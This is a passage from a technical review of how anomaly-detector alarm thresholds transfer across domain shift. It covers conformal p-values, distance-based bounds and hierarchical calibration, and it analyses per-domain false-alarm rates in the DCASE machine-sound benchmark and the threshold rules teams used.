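In the earlier Gaussian example with an offset of 1.5, the KS distance is 0.55. A threshold with 10% false alarms in the source domain can therefore have at most 65% in the target domain, and the actual rate is 59%. The KS distance is also sensitive to a change of spread, which comparing random pairs of normal clips missed. It is 0.16 in the earlier case where the target scores have the same mean but twice the standard deviation.

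Much of the literature instead uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability over any set of scores, not only those above a threshold, so it is never smaller than the KS distance. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber et al., 2022) bounds how much a shift can raise the false alarm rate by a weighted sum of total variation distances. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves that the KS distance can replace the total variation distance when all the source scores follow one distribution. In the Gaussian example both distances are 0.55, but the simplified form of the 2022 bound doubles this to about 1.1, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 1.

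The relevant distance is between the score distributions in the two conditions, so it depends on the detector as well as the machine. A proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the fact that turning data into scores cannot increase the total variation distance. Two conditions may sound very different and still have similar scores.

Without some limit on the distance between the source and target distributions, source data cannot guarantee a target false-alarm rate below 100%. A rule that sets φ from source recordings alone would choose the same φ even if every healthy clip in the target condition scored above it. The only exception is a detector that never raises an alarm. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the same point about arbitrary test distributions. Because the total variation distance is impractical to estimate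 directly, it proposes bounds computed from unlabelled data from the new condition.

Measuring the KS distance accurately takes many target clips. Mkrtchian (2026), in *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration*, compared source clips with five held-out target clips at a time, and calculated that the measured distance would average about 0.36 even if the two domains had identical score distributions. With all ten DCASE target clips, the measured cumulative curve can differ from the true one by up to 0.41 at 95% confidence. Even a measured distance of zero would therefore guarantee only that a threshold set for 10% false alarms on source clips gives at most about 51% on target clips. Reducing the 0.41 margin to 0.05 takes about 740 target clips.

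Checking the false-alarm rate at a single threshold takes far fewer clips than checking the whole curve. If ten healthy target clips all score below the threshold φ, the target false-alarm rate is below 26% with 95% confidence, because at a higher rate the chance of all ten scoring below φ would be less than 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. If 29 clips all score below φ, the limit is 10%.

### Conformal p-values

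Conformal prediction is a family of methods that give guarantees without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study its use for one-class detectors. The engineer splits the normal recordings in two, trains the detector on one part and scores the other part, the calibration set. If the calibration set has n clips, the conformal p-value of a new clip with score s is

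p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate the engineer has chosen. With 99 calibration clips and α = 5%, that happens when at most four calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, so the threshold φ is the fifth-highest calibration score.

Araz and Spannowsky (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*. If the new clip is normal and comes from the same conditions as the calibration clips, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. With 99 calibration clips, it is among the top five of the 100 scores with probability 5%. In general, the probability of a false alarm is ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n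 + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only lower this probability.

The calibration clips must be separate from the clips used to train the network. A network reproduces its training clips well, so they tend to score lower than a new healthy clip would, and the new clip's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among them. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) lists this separation as a requirement alongside exchangeability. The DCASE baseline does not meet this requirement because it takes its 90th-percentile threshold from the training clips.

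The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 99 calibration clips and α = 10%, the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With nine clips the average is still 10%, but the rate exceeds 20% for 13% of calibration sets (0.8⁹). Bates and colleagues warn that many users will therefore have an unlucky calibration set and a rate that stays too high. They construct stricter p-values that hold for at least a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but using them means detecting somewhat fewer anomalies.

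Every alarm at one plant depends on the same calibration set, so errors accumulate when an operator combines evidence from many clips. Bates and colleagues analyse Fisher's test, a standard way of combining p-values into one result. With three times as many new clips as calibration clips, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 20.5% of the time, even with no shift.

### When calibration and use come from different conditions

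Domain shift violates exchangeability. If an engineer calibrates on summer recordings and winter raises the scores of healthy clips, a healthy winter clip is more likely than not to rank near the top. In the Gaussian example, calibrating for 5% false alarms in the source again gives about 44% in the target, no matter how many source clips the engineer uses. Paul and Kuchibhotla's result caps the loss at the KS distance. A small shift therefore does little harm, but a large one can void the guarantee.

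The p-values of healthy clips should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a pile-up near 0 is evidence that exchangeability has failed. Araz and Spannowsky demonstrate such a failure in particle physics. Physicists searching for a new particle score collisions in one window of mass and calibrate on collisions from neighbouring windows. In the LHC Olympics, a public simulated dataset, the anomaly score depended on mass, so ordinary collisions inside the window scored higher than those beside it. Without correction, ordinary collisions alone produced an apparent excess of about 46 standard deviations, where five conventionally count as a discovery. Weighting the calibration scores removed the excess.

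### A separate threshold for each condition

The most direct fix is to calibrate separately in each condition, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration. The conformal guarantee then holds within every condition. This method requires new normal data from each condition, and the engineer must know which condition a new clip comes from, a label that DCASE withholds. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) says that recalibrating for every application domain could be a very large burden.

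Having few calibration clips also limits how low the alarm level α can usefully be set. The count in the formula cannot fall below zero, so the smallest p-value that k clips can produce is 1/(k + 1). If α is below that, the detector never raises an alarm, however extreme the new score.

| Healthy clips from the new condition | Lowest alarm level that can ever trigger |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 11.1% |
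| 10 | 9.1% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 8,639 | 0.012%, or one false alarm a day at 360 clips an hour |

The last row amounts to a full day of healthy recording. With the ten target clips in DCASE, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 9.1%, or about 33 false alarms an hour on a machine recorded continuously.

An engineer can go below the limit by assuming a shape for the tail of the score distribution, as the DCASE baseline does with its gamma curve. Mkrtchian's method for DCASE also fits a curve to each domain's scores and extends it past the highest calibration score. With ten calibration clips, all of the partial AUC's range except false-alarm rates between 9.1% and 10% depends on that extension.

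Mkrtchian calls the result an approximate equalization of false-alarm rates and lists why no conformal guarantee applies. The calibration scores depend on each other, because the method scores each clip against all the others. The method also interpolates between scores, and it has to guess each test clip's domain from its similarity to the training clips. Compared with raw scores, it roughly halved the difference in false-alarm rates between domains.

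### Weighting calibration clips that resemble the new condition

Sometimes the new condition is a different mixture of things already recorded. A motor may have run mostly fast in summer and mostly slow in winter, with some slow running in both. If a healthy motor sounds the same at any given speed all year, only the proportions have changed, which is known as covariate shift. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration score by the density ratio, which is how much more common that kind of input is in the new condition than in the old one. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, write the p-value for anomaly detection as

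p = (w + sum of wᵢ over calibration clips scoring ≥ s) / (w + sum of all wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration clip i and w is the weight of the new clip.

Suppose the calibration set has 900 fast and 100 slow summer clips, and 90% of winter running is slow. Each slow clip gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each fast clip a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so the weights add up to 1,000. The smallest p-value for a slow winter clip is then 9/1,009, or 0.9%, compared with 0.1% without weights. Hennhöfer and Preisach also use the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 1,000 summer clips are equivalent to about 123 winter clips.

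Weighting by speed fails if the motor never ran slowly during calibration, because there are no slow clips to give more weight. It would not help with DCASE's slide-rail data, where none of the target speeds appear in the source.

The guarantee also assumes a known density ratio, which engineers rarely have. Hennhöfer and Preisach estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones and converting its predicted probabilities into weights. This requires a batch of new inputs, and under the DCASE rules only the ten target clips are available.

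When a few clips carry most of the weight, the smallest possible p-value can be too high to trigger any alarm. Adding a random number removes this limit, but an unlucky draw may then cause an obvious fault to be missed. Hennhöfer and Preisach propose fitting a smooth curve to the weighted scores. In their experiments, this found anomalies where the counting formula found none. Its guarantee is only approximate, but improves as the calibration set grows.

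### Testing alarms after domain adaptation

Another approach moves the source data to resemble the target data before looking for anomalies. *CAD-DA* (Duy, Lin and Takeuchi, 2023) does this with optimal transport, which matches source points to target points at the smallest total squared distance. A simple detector then flags target points far from the median. Because the same data are used both to choose the suspicious points and to test them, wrongly flagged normal points come out significant far too often in an ordinary test.

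The correction computes each p-value only over datasets in which the same procedure would have flagged the same points. Under Gaussian noise, the test statistic then follows a truncated normal distribution, so its p-value can be calculated exactly. At a 5% significance level, in one experiment based on heart-disease data from two hospitals, ordinary p-values gave false-positive rates of 60% and 70% in runs of 120 and 240 repetitions, while the corrected p-values gave 4% and 5%.

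The method requires Gaussian noise with a covariance that is known or can be estimated from independent data, and a detector whose steps reduce to linear or quadratic inequalities. A deep network's reconstruction error does not obviously meet these requirements. The method also checks alarms within a batch of target data, so it does not provide a threshold that an engineer could set before that data arrives.

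### Four healthy images per product

*How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) is the most detailed test of these limits on real detectors. It evaluates a detector that learns each factory product from one to eight normal photographs. The test covers 15 product categories from the MVTec AD dataset and 12 from VisA.

The detector uses DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, without further training. DINOv2 turns each image into a 37 × 37 grid of patches, with 384 numbers per patch. The detector finds the main directions in which the patches of the normal images vary, then measures how much of each new patch lies outside those directions. The anomaly score is the average of the 14 largest of these measurements, about 1% of the patches.

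To calibrate, the researchers left out each normal image in turn, refitted the detector on the others and scored the image left out. They then applied the conformal formula to the resulting scores. This is not quite a conformal guarantee, because each calibration score comes from a detector fitted on one image fewer than the detector in use. The normal images were clean, and the researchers altered only the test images, in four ways. At a nominal level of 20%, the false-alarm rates were:

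| Change to the test images | MVTec, 4 normal images | MVTec, 8 | VisA, 4 | VisA, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34.1% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 24.8% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Blur | 21.9% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 9.8% |
| Level actually in force | 20% | 11.1% | 20% | 11.1% |

With eight images, the possible p-values are multiples of 1/9, so a nominal 20% level is effectively 11.1%. Relative to the effective level, noise on MVTec raised the false-alarm rate more with eight images than with four, though the absolute rate was lower with eight. At nominal levels of 10% and below, there were no alarms with either four or eight images, so the detection rate was zero.

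Some of the excess false alarms on MVTec occur even without a shift. With four normal images, the false-alarm rate on clean test images was 21.2%. Noise added about 13 points to this rate, and blur added less than one. Refitting the detector so that calibration and test scores were based on the same number of images raised the clean rate to 25.7%.

The 34.1% is also an average over very different products. With noise, the median category had a false alarm rate of 21.5%, but a quarter of the categories had rates above 48%. Noise raised the median category's scores by only about 4%. On VisA it barely changed the scores, which is consistent with the lack of extra false alarms there. Thai and Nguyen caution that these score changes do not explain why the two datasets respond differently.

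With four clean normal images, the detector ranked images better on MVTec (AUC 0.94) than on VisA (0.87), yet its threshold was less reliable on MVTec. False-alarm rates were low on VisA, but the detector caught around 60% of defects there, compared with 88% on MVTec.

### Counting categories instead of images

If four images of a new product are too few, images of other products might help. Thai and Nguyen tested this with a procedure called CRESS. It first rescales scores using each product category's own normal images, then splits the other categories into three groups. The first group is used to convert scores into ranks, the second to choose up to 20 candidate thresholds, and the third to test them. A candidate passes if a 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is no higher than the nominal level. CRESS returns the largest threshold that passes. If none passes, it returns zero, and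 the detector never raises an alarm.

The number of categories needed follows from a worst case. Suppose that in a share q of all possible categories every normal image triggers an alarm, and in the remaining categories none does. The average false-alarm rate for a new category is then q. If n categories come independently from this population, all of them are silent with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% bound may be wrong at most 5% of the time, so after n silent categories it cannot rule out any q for which (1 − q)ⁿ is above 0.05. To certify a level α, the engineer therefore needs

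n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

| | α = 20% | α = 10% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any distribution-free 95% bound | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| Minimum for CRESS with one candidate threshold | 60 | 240 | 958 |

The first row assumes no false alarms in any category, and even then the counts are necessary but not sufficient. CRESS needs more because it divides the permitted 5% error between several levels and two kinds of analysis, and because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages that is loose when the observed rate is zero.

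The experiment had three or four categories for testing, so even with no false alarms the bound could be no lower than 63% or 53%, respectively. Using more of the data for testing would not have solved the problem, because the other groups need at least one category each, which leaves at most 13 for testing.

All 960 configurations returned a threshold of zero. They combined four pairings of datasets, four ways of choosing source images, four numbers of normal images, three levels and five image conditions. The lowest upper bound was 95%. These results confirm the arithmetic but add little further evidence, because all 960 runs had the same shortage of categories.

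When the researchers counted images instead of categories, they had 72 to 191 units per test, and CRESS returned usable thresholds for 37% to 60% of the combinations of target category and image sample. An example shows why the two analyses disagree. Suppose four categories supply 40 normal images each and none of the images triggers an alarm. The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 1.9% if all 160 images count as independent, but 53% if only the four categories do.

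The 1.9% figure applies to another image from the same mixture of four products. An engineer adding a fifth product needs to know how much products differ, and more photographs of the first four provide almost no information about that. Similarly, a thousand clips of machine sound from one microphone position are evidence about only that position.

Pooling all the other categories into one calibration set, without any certificate, allows a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, which four or eight images alone could never reach. The actual rate was 7.5% within MVTec and 6.0% within VisA. Thresholds from MVTec gave a rate of 2.8% on VisA but detected only 17% of the defects there.

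### Assumptions that let smaller samples suffice

The counts of 14, 29 and 59 apply to deterministic bounds that use only independent category results and hold for any distribution of those results. Relaxing the 95% confidence requirement lowers the counts considerably. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) assumes that groups are exchangeable with each other and that observations are exchangeable within each group. Its method gives each of K calibration groups a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among the group's observations, and reserves the remaining 1/(K + 1) for the new group, as if its scores were infinitely high.

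Applied to alarms, this gives a usable threshold whenever 1/(K + 1) ≤ α, where K is the number of source conditions and α is the target false alarm rate. Four conditions are enough for 20%, nine for 10% and 19 for 5%. With only one, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 50%. The guarantee is an average over the source conditions sampled and the new condition. A rate of 10% could therefore mean 10% in every new condition, or no false alarms in nine conditions out of ten and constant false alarms in the tenth.

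*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) adds the case where the engineer has a few observations from the new group. The method uses half of them to adapt the scores to the group and the rest for calibration. To make the new group comparable with the others, the method assigns it the size of a randomly chosen reference group and gives the missing observations infinitely high scores. It assumes that the groups are exchangeable, that observations within each group are independent, and that a group's size is unrelated to its other characteristics.

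Ten early observations lower the floor very little. If the borrowed size is 100, they reduce the reserved weight by only about 5%, so the benefit must come mainly from better-adapted scores. Mallick and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on US income data, with geographic areas as groups. The engineer has to judge whether factories, microphones or seasons are exchangeable. A deliberately chosen new condition, such as a speed outside the old range, is unlikely to be exchangeable with the old ones.

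A limit on the shift can also guarantee a maximum false-alarm rate. Thai and Nguyen note that a source threshold carries over to a particular target category if normal images there trigger alarms no more often than the source bound allows. Similarly, if an engineer knows that winter raises healthy scores by at most b, raising the summer threshold by b keeps the false-alarm rate within its maximum in both seasons. In the Gaussian example, with b = 1.5 and a 10% maximum, the shared threshold becomes 2.78. The detector still catches 76% of faults in the target domain, but its detection rate in the source domain falls from 76% to 22%.

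## Results from the machine-sound benchmark

With ten healthy clips from a new condition, the lowest false-alarm rate an engineer can guarantee is about 9%. DCASE Task 2 gives each team ten such clips, so its results show how detectors perform with that little target data. The official ranking does not depend on thresholds, but the organizers also publish the detection rate and precision of each team's normal-or-anomalous decisions. For many systems, readers can calculate the false-alarm rate in each domain from these figures.

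### Five editions with a single threshold

Every edition since 2022 has kept the split of 990 source and 10 target clips for training, with 200 test clips divided evenly between the domains and between normal and anomalous. Teams build their systems on the published development data, in which each test clip is labeled with its domain and condition. The organizers rank the systems on separately published evaluation data, whose test clips lack these labels.

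In 2022, Dohi and colleagues used the same seven machine types in the development and evaluation data: toy cars, toy trains, fans, gearboxes, bearings, slide rails and valves. Each type had three sections in the development data and three more in the evaluation data. A team could therefore test a threshold rule on faulty fans and then apply it to other fans.

Since 2023, the evaluation machines have been of types absent from the development data, with one section per type. Nishida and colleagues call this the first-shot problem. They reason that a customer may own a single new machine and have no recordings of it broken, so there is nothing to tune a detector on. One 2026 entry had the highest AUC of any entry on the development fan, 92%, but its AUCs on the five evaluation machines ranged from 48% to 70%, and it finished 140th.

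The last two editions provided data to help systems handle background noise. In 2025 the organizers supplied extra recordings of either the machine without noise or the noise without the machine. A plant can make these only by stopping the surrounding noise or the machine. In 2026 every recording instead had two channels, from one microphone close to the machine and another farther away. The far microphone picks up relatively more noise, so a system can use it to identify the background noise in the near recording.

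The 2026 evaluation machines were a toy drone, a toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a blower dust collector. The organizers recorded them in a laboratory and played background noise from factories and suburban areas through loudspeakers in the same room. DCASE says the faulty sounds came from machines the organizers had damaged on purpose. Five of the seven development machines are partly simulated. For these, the organizers measured how sound travels from the machine and the loudspeakers to each microphone, then applied the measurements to older recordings.

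### The 2022 baselines

The clearest failure in the 2022 baseline results is on section 02 of the toy train. Over five training runs, the autoencoder's average AUC was 84% with normal clips from the source domain and 16% with normal clips from the target domain. A healthy train in the target condition therefore got a higher anomaly score than a random faulty train in about 84% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

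An offset between the domains cannot fully explain this. By the same reasoning as for the toy car, the AUC within the target domain was at most 0.31, even if healthy target trains outscored every faulty source train. Faulty target trains therefore usually scored lower than healthy ones. Recalibrating the threshold for the target domain would not have helped, because a high score there was evidence of health.

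The target AUC also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the source AUC. An engineer who trained the network once and tested it only in the source condition would have seen a stable, fairly good detector. Section 02 of the toy car was similar, with an AUC of 99% in the source condition and 27% in the target condition.

These two sections were extreme, but a target AUC below 50% was common. The autoencoder's target AUC was below 50% in ten of the 18 non-bearing sections. This count excludes the bearing sections because their printed results are identical for the two baselines, so one set is probably a misprint.

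The second baseline was a classifier, based on the image-recognition network MobileNetV2, trained to identify which section a clip came from. Clips whose section it had trouble identifying got high anomaly scores. On section 02 of the toy train, its AUC was 63% in the source and 44% in the target. The gap between domains was much smaller, but much of that reduction came from a lower source AUC, and both figures varied by more than 20 points between runs.

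### What separated the top teams in 2022

Dohi and colleagues analysed 81 submissions from 31 teams, of which 22 beat the classifier baseline. Among the top ten teams, rank had a correlation of −0.862 with target AUC and −0.033 with source AUC. The best rank is 1, so a negative correlation means that better-ranked teams tended to have higher AUC. Dohi and colleagues conclude that handling domain shift was the key to a better rank.

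With only ten teams, the correlations are imprecise. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.97 to −0.51 for target AUC and from −0.65 to 0.61 for source AUC. The data therefore support a strong link with target AUC but do not rule out a moderate one with source AUC. The published target AUC rises both when an offset shrinks and when faults become easier to tell apart, so the correlation cannot show which of these the better teams achieved.

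The teams tried two ways of handling the shift. Some mixed the domains during training, for instance by blending source and target clips into intermediate examples, so the network would learn features common to both. Others distinguished between the domains. The first- and sixth-placed teams measured a test clip's distance from each domain and scored it against the nearer one, while the teams in second to fifth place trained classifiers to recognize domains or attributes.

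Telling the domains apart worked better, especially in the target domain. Dohi and colleagues suggest that this is because the method defines normal separately for each domain. They add that it assumes the target training clips cover every kind of target condition in the test. A clip recorded at a motor speed absent from those ten training clips might be assigned to the wrong domain or fit neither.

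### The 2026 ranking

The 2026 ranking contains 175 entries, including the organizers' two baselines. The winning entry, from the team DCASE lists as Fujimura_MERL, had an official score of 70.24. It averages three subsystems built on BEATs, an audio model pretrained on other sounds. The best entry from any other team scored 65.46. The autoencoder baseline ranked 68th with a score of 59.80.

The table compares the winner with the autoencoder on each machine. The last two columns give the average detection rate at false-alarm rates up to 10%, converted from the published partial AUC using the rescaling described earlier.

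| Machine | Autoencoder AUC, source / target | Winner AUC, source / target | Autoencoder, faults detected | Winner, faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy drone | 71% / 47% | 73% / 71% | 15% | 31% |
| Toothbrush | 59% / 64% | 69% / 67% | 24% | 27% |
| Sewing machine | 65% / 61% | 75% / 68% | 20% | 41% |
| Sander | 67% / 44% | 72% / 67% | 7% | 19% |
| Blower dust collector | 69% / 88% | 81% / 98% | 27% | 54% |

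The winner's advantage over the autoencoder on the toy drone and the sander is nearly all in the target domain. On the drone, its AUC is 24 points higher than the autoencoder's in the target domain and one point higher in the source domain. At false-alarm rates a plant might accept, the best entry still misses most faults on four of the five machines.

For the dust collector, healthy clips from the target were easier to tell from faults than healthy clips from the source, although 99% of the training clips came from the source. Most other entries show the same reversal of the usual pattern. An engineer therefore cannot assume that excess false alarms will always come from the less familiar condition.

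The link between rank and target AUC appears again in 2026. For the best entry from each of the ten highest-ranked teams, rank has a correlation of −0.78 with target AUC and −0.36 with source AUC. Each AUC here is the harmonic mean over the five machines, which is how DCASE averages them. A high AUC in only one domain was not enough for a high rank. The entry with the highest average source AUC, 74.8%, had a target AUC of 52.4% and finished 58th. The entry with the highest average target AUC, 73.9%, had a source AUC of 56.0% and finished 37th.

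The gains from the baseline's second mode, the organizers' remedy for domain mismatch, did not carry over to new machines. On the development data, this mode raised the target AUC for five of the seven machines, including the toy car (from 38% to 53%). On the evaluation machines, it lowered the target AUC from 64% to 39% for the toothbrush and from 61% to 44% for the sewing machine. Its official score was 54.76, five points below the simple mode's, and it finished 137th.

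### False-alarm rates in each domain

DCASE publishes one detection rate and one precision per machine for each entry's decisions, without separating the domains. Its results page does not explain how it combines the domains, but the detection rate is very likely the harmonic mean of the two domains' rates. The autoencoder's published detection rate for the toy drone, for example, is 61.61%. With 50 faulty clips in each domain, both the overall rate and the ordinary average of the two domains' rates would be whole percentages. The harmonic mean of 48% and 86% is 61.61%, and no other pair of possible rates gives that figure. Twenty other published detection rates, from nine entries, also match a harmonic mean of two rates in steps of 2%.

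At detection rates of 48% and 86%, the autoencoder caught 24 faulty drones in one domain and 43 in the other. Its published precision of 55.32% is the harmonic mean of the precisions in the two domains. That value is possible only if there were 17 false alarms among the 50 healthy clips in the first domain and 39 in the second, which gives precisions of 24/41 and 43/82.

This gives false-alarm rates of 34% and 78% at the same threshold. The arithmetic doesn't determine which rate belongs to which domain, but the 78% is almost certainly the target's, because the AUCs show that healthy target drones outscored faulty ones far more often than healthy source drones did. The same method gives the following rates for the autoencoder on all five machines. The organizers set the autoencoder's threshold to give 10% false alarms.

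| Machine | False alarms, source | False alarms, target | Detections, source | Detections, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy drone | 34% | 78% | 48% | 86% |
| Toothbrush | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sewing machine | 62% or 64% | 64% or 62% | 68% or 78% | 78% or 68% |
| Sander | 60% | 96% | 80% | 94% |
| Blower dust collector | 92% or 94% | 76% or 74% | 98% | 100% |

The threshold failed to transfer on the drone, the sander and the dust collector, where the rates in the two domains differed by 44, 36 and about 18 percentage points. With 50 healthy clips per domain, each rate is uncertain by 10 points or more. The drone's 95% intervals are roughly 22% to 48% for the source and 65% to 87% for the target, so its gap is too large to be chance.

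The threshold also failed without any shift. The lowest source rate in the table is 34%, more than three times the intended 10%, although 990 of the 1,000 training clips came from the source condition. On the sewing machine, the rates are nearly equal in the two domains, and both are more than six times the intended rate. One likely cause is that the baseline sets the threshold on its own training clips. Setting it on held-back source clips might lower these rates, but it would not close the gap between the domains.

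The winner's decisions were better but still uneven across domains. On the toy drone, its two AUCs were almost equal, at 73% and 71%, but at the threshold the team chose, it raised false alarms on 10% of healthy clips in one domain and 34% in the other, and detected 34% and 78% of the faults. The AUCs did not reveal this difference because they summarize performance over the whole range of thresholds. The threshold transferred much better on the sander, with false-alarm rates of 16% and 22%.

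On the dust collector, the winning system had an AUC of 88.64% and detected every fault, but it also raised alarms on 65 of the 100 healthy clips. Its precision was therefore 60.61%, or 100 correct alarms out of 165. At the 360 clips an hour used earlier, a healthy machine would trigger 234 false alarms an hour.

### How the teams set their thresholds

Fourteen of the 175 entries raised an alarm on every clip of all five machines, including the best entries from two teams, which finished 29th and 32nd. Other teams' entries seldom raised an alarm. The 20th-place entry had published detection rates of 10% to 17%. On the toy drone, it detected 6% of the faults in one domain and 30% in the other, with two false alarms among 100 healthy clips. Its official score was half a point higher than that of the 29th-place entry, so a plant comparing the two scores would hardly notice how much the entries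 differ in how often they raise an alarm.

The published detection rate is the harmonic mean of the rates in the two domains, so it is zero if either rate is zero. A published rate of 0% may therefore mean that the system found faults in one domain but none in the other. The 43rd entry, for example, has a published detection rate of 0% on the sewing machine and 96% on the dust collector. The sewing machine result does not prove that the threshold was too high in both domains.

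Some teams told the organizers how they set the threshold. All the rules in the table use only normal training clips.

| Threshold rule | Intended false-alarm rate | Entries, by rank | Published detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of a fitted gamma curve | 10% | Organizers' autoencoder (68) | 62% to 100% |
| Same | 10% | A team's own run of that autoencoder (126) | 82% to 100% |
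| Same | 10% | Three BEATs-based detectors from the same team (103, 156, 170) | 0% to 29% |
| 90th percentile of the training scores | 10% | Nearest-neighbour detectors (32, 46, 67, 69) | 100%, with an alarm on every healthy clip |
| Value that 5% of training clips exceed | 5% | Nearest-neighbour detectors (29, 36, 50, 74) | 100%, with an alarm on every healthy clip |
| 99th percentile of the training scores | 1% | Rank-based ensembles (151, 158, 159, 161) | 0% to 4% |

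The second and third rows come from one team that used the same gamma rule with four detectors. Most clips raised an alarm with the autoencoder, but few did with the BEATs-based detectors. The rule's behaviour therefore depends on how a detector's training scores relate to its new scores, and a percentile that works for one detector may fail for another. The detectors differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison of threshold rules.

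The fourth and fifth rows are stranger because a stricter target still gave an alarm on every clip. Both groups of detectors score a clip by its distance from the most similar stored normal clips. If a team scores its training clips against a store that already contains them, each clip matches itself at a distance of zero, and the resulting threshold is far too low for new clips. This is a guess about these entries, but it would explain the result. Leaving each clip out of the store while scoring it easily avoids the problem.

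On the dust collector, one BEATs-based detector in the third row raised false alarms on 12% and 14% of healthy clips in the two domains, close to its 10% target. The threshold therefore transferred, but the detector was of little use, detecting only 20% and 22% of the faults because its AUC was 62%.

#### Alarms on exactly half the clips

Many high-ranked entries have nearly equal precision and detection rates on every machine. This happens when the number of alarms equals the number of faulty clips, because there are then as many false alarms as missed faults. For the entry ranked 17th, the published figures determine the exact number of alarms on four of the five machines, and it was 100 out of 200 test clips on all four. On the fifth, the sander, it was between 99 and 101. The entry ranked third also raised exactly 100 alarms on the toy drone and on the dust collector.

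A threshold set on normal training clips would be very unlikely to flag exactly half the test clips each time. Setting the threshold at the median test score would do so, but the rules forbid it. The published figures don't show how these teams chose their thresholds. A median threshold works only because the organizers made half the test clips faulty. In a factory where nearly every clip is healthy, it would give a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

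Even a threshold at the middle of the scores gives different false-alarm rates in the two domains. On the dust collector, the 17th entry raised false alarms on 40% of healthy clips in one domain and 4% in the other. Judging by the AUCs, the 40% rate is probably from the source domain.

The F1 scores that DCASE publishes beside these decisions do little to identify good thresholds. An entry that raises an alarm on every clip scores 66.67%. The winner scores lower than that on four of the five machines, at 56% to 65%, and higher only on the dust collector, at 75%.

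### Limits of the benchmark's design

The faults are staged, so the detection rates depend on how badly the organizers damaged the machines. A worn bearing may sound different from one broken on purpose. Wear also usually develops over weeks, while each test clip lasts only 6 to 16 seconds and comes without a history. The false-alarm rates are more trustworthy than the detection rates because they do not depend on the faults.

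The benchmark has as many faulty clips as healthy ones, so precision is much higher than it would be in a plant. If one clip in a thousand came from a faulty dust collector, then at the winner's detection rate of 100% and false-alarm rate of 65%, only about 0.15% of alarms would be real, compared with 61% in the benchmark.

Two domains also represent changing conditions only coarsely. A real motor can drift through many speeds, and the results can't show whether false alarms rise gradually or jump at some point as conditions move away from the training data. Each edition also gives teams ten clips from the target domain in advance. A condition nobody has recorded is a harder test, and Dohi and colleagues say further work is needed to show whether methods that classify domains can handle it.

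The laboratory noise is more favourable than factory noise. The organizers recorded it beforehand, played it from fixed loudspeakers, and kept the microphones in the same place for each machine type. A microphone in a plant may also pick up neighbouring machines that start, stop and move.

The benchmark has too few healthy clips to measure low false-alarm rates precisely. With 50 clips in a domain, the smallest nonzero rate that can be observed is 2%, or about seven false alarms an hour on a machine recorded continuously. An entry with no false alarms in a domain may still have a true rate of up to 6% there, at 95% confidence, or about 21 false alarms an hour.

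## Experiments on making one threshold fit all domains

At a single threshold, the organizers' 2026 autoencoder raised false alarms on 34% of healthy toy drones in one domain and 78% in the other. To close such gaps, some researchers leave the neural network unchanged and rescale its scores so that a given score means the same thing in both domains. Others change how they train the network. Rescaling takes much less effort, since it takes seconds per machine and an engineer can add it to a detector that already works.

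### Why healthy target clips score higher

Most of these repairs apply to detectors that compare clips instead of reconstructing them. A network turns each clip into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the detector stores the embeddings of the 1,000 normal training clips as references. The anomaly score of a new clip x is its distance to the nearest reference clip y:

A(x) = min over y of D(x, y)

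D is usually the cosine distance, which grows with the angle between two embeddings.

*Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why healthy target clips tend to lie farther from their nearest reference than healthy source clips do. Training packs familiar sounds into compact clusters, but nearly all of those sounds come from the source domain, so target clips may scatter more widely. There are also only ten target references, which leaves large gaps between them.

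The gaps between reference clips matter even if the two domains are equally spread out. If 990 source clips and ten target clips fill regions of the same size in ten dimensions, the typical straight-line distance to the nearest reference is about 1.6 times as large in the target domain (99 to the power 1/10). The score can therefore rise by about 60% without any change in the machine.

### Scoring against the closer domain

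The oldest repair in the DCASE baseline is its second mode, which measures each reconstruction error against both domains and keeps the smaller result. Harada and colleagues use a Mahalanobis distance, which expresses an error in units of its usual spread and allows for correlations between frequency bands:

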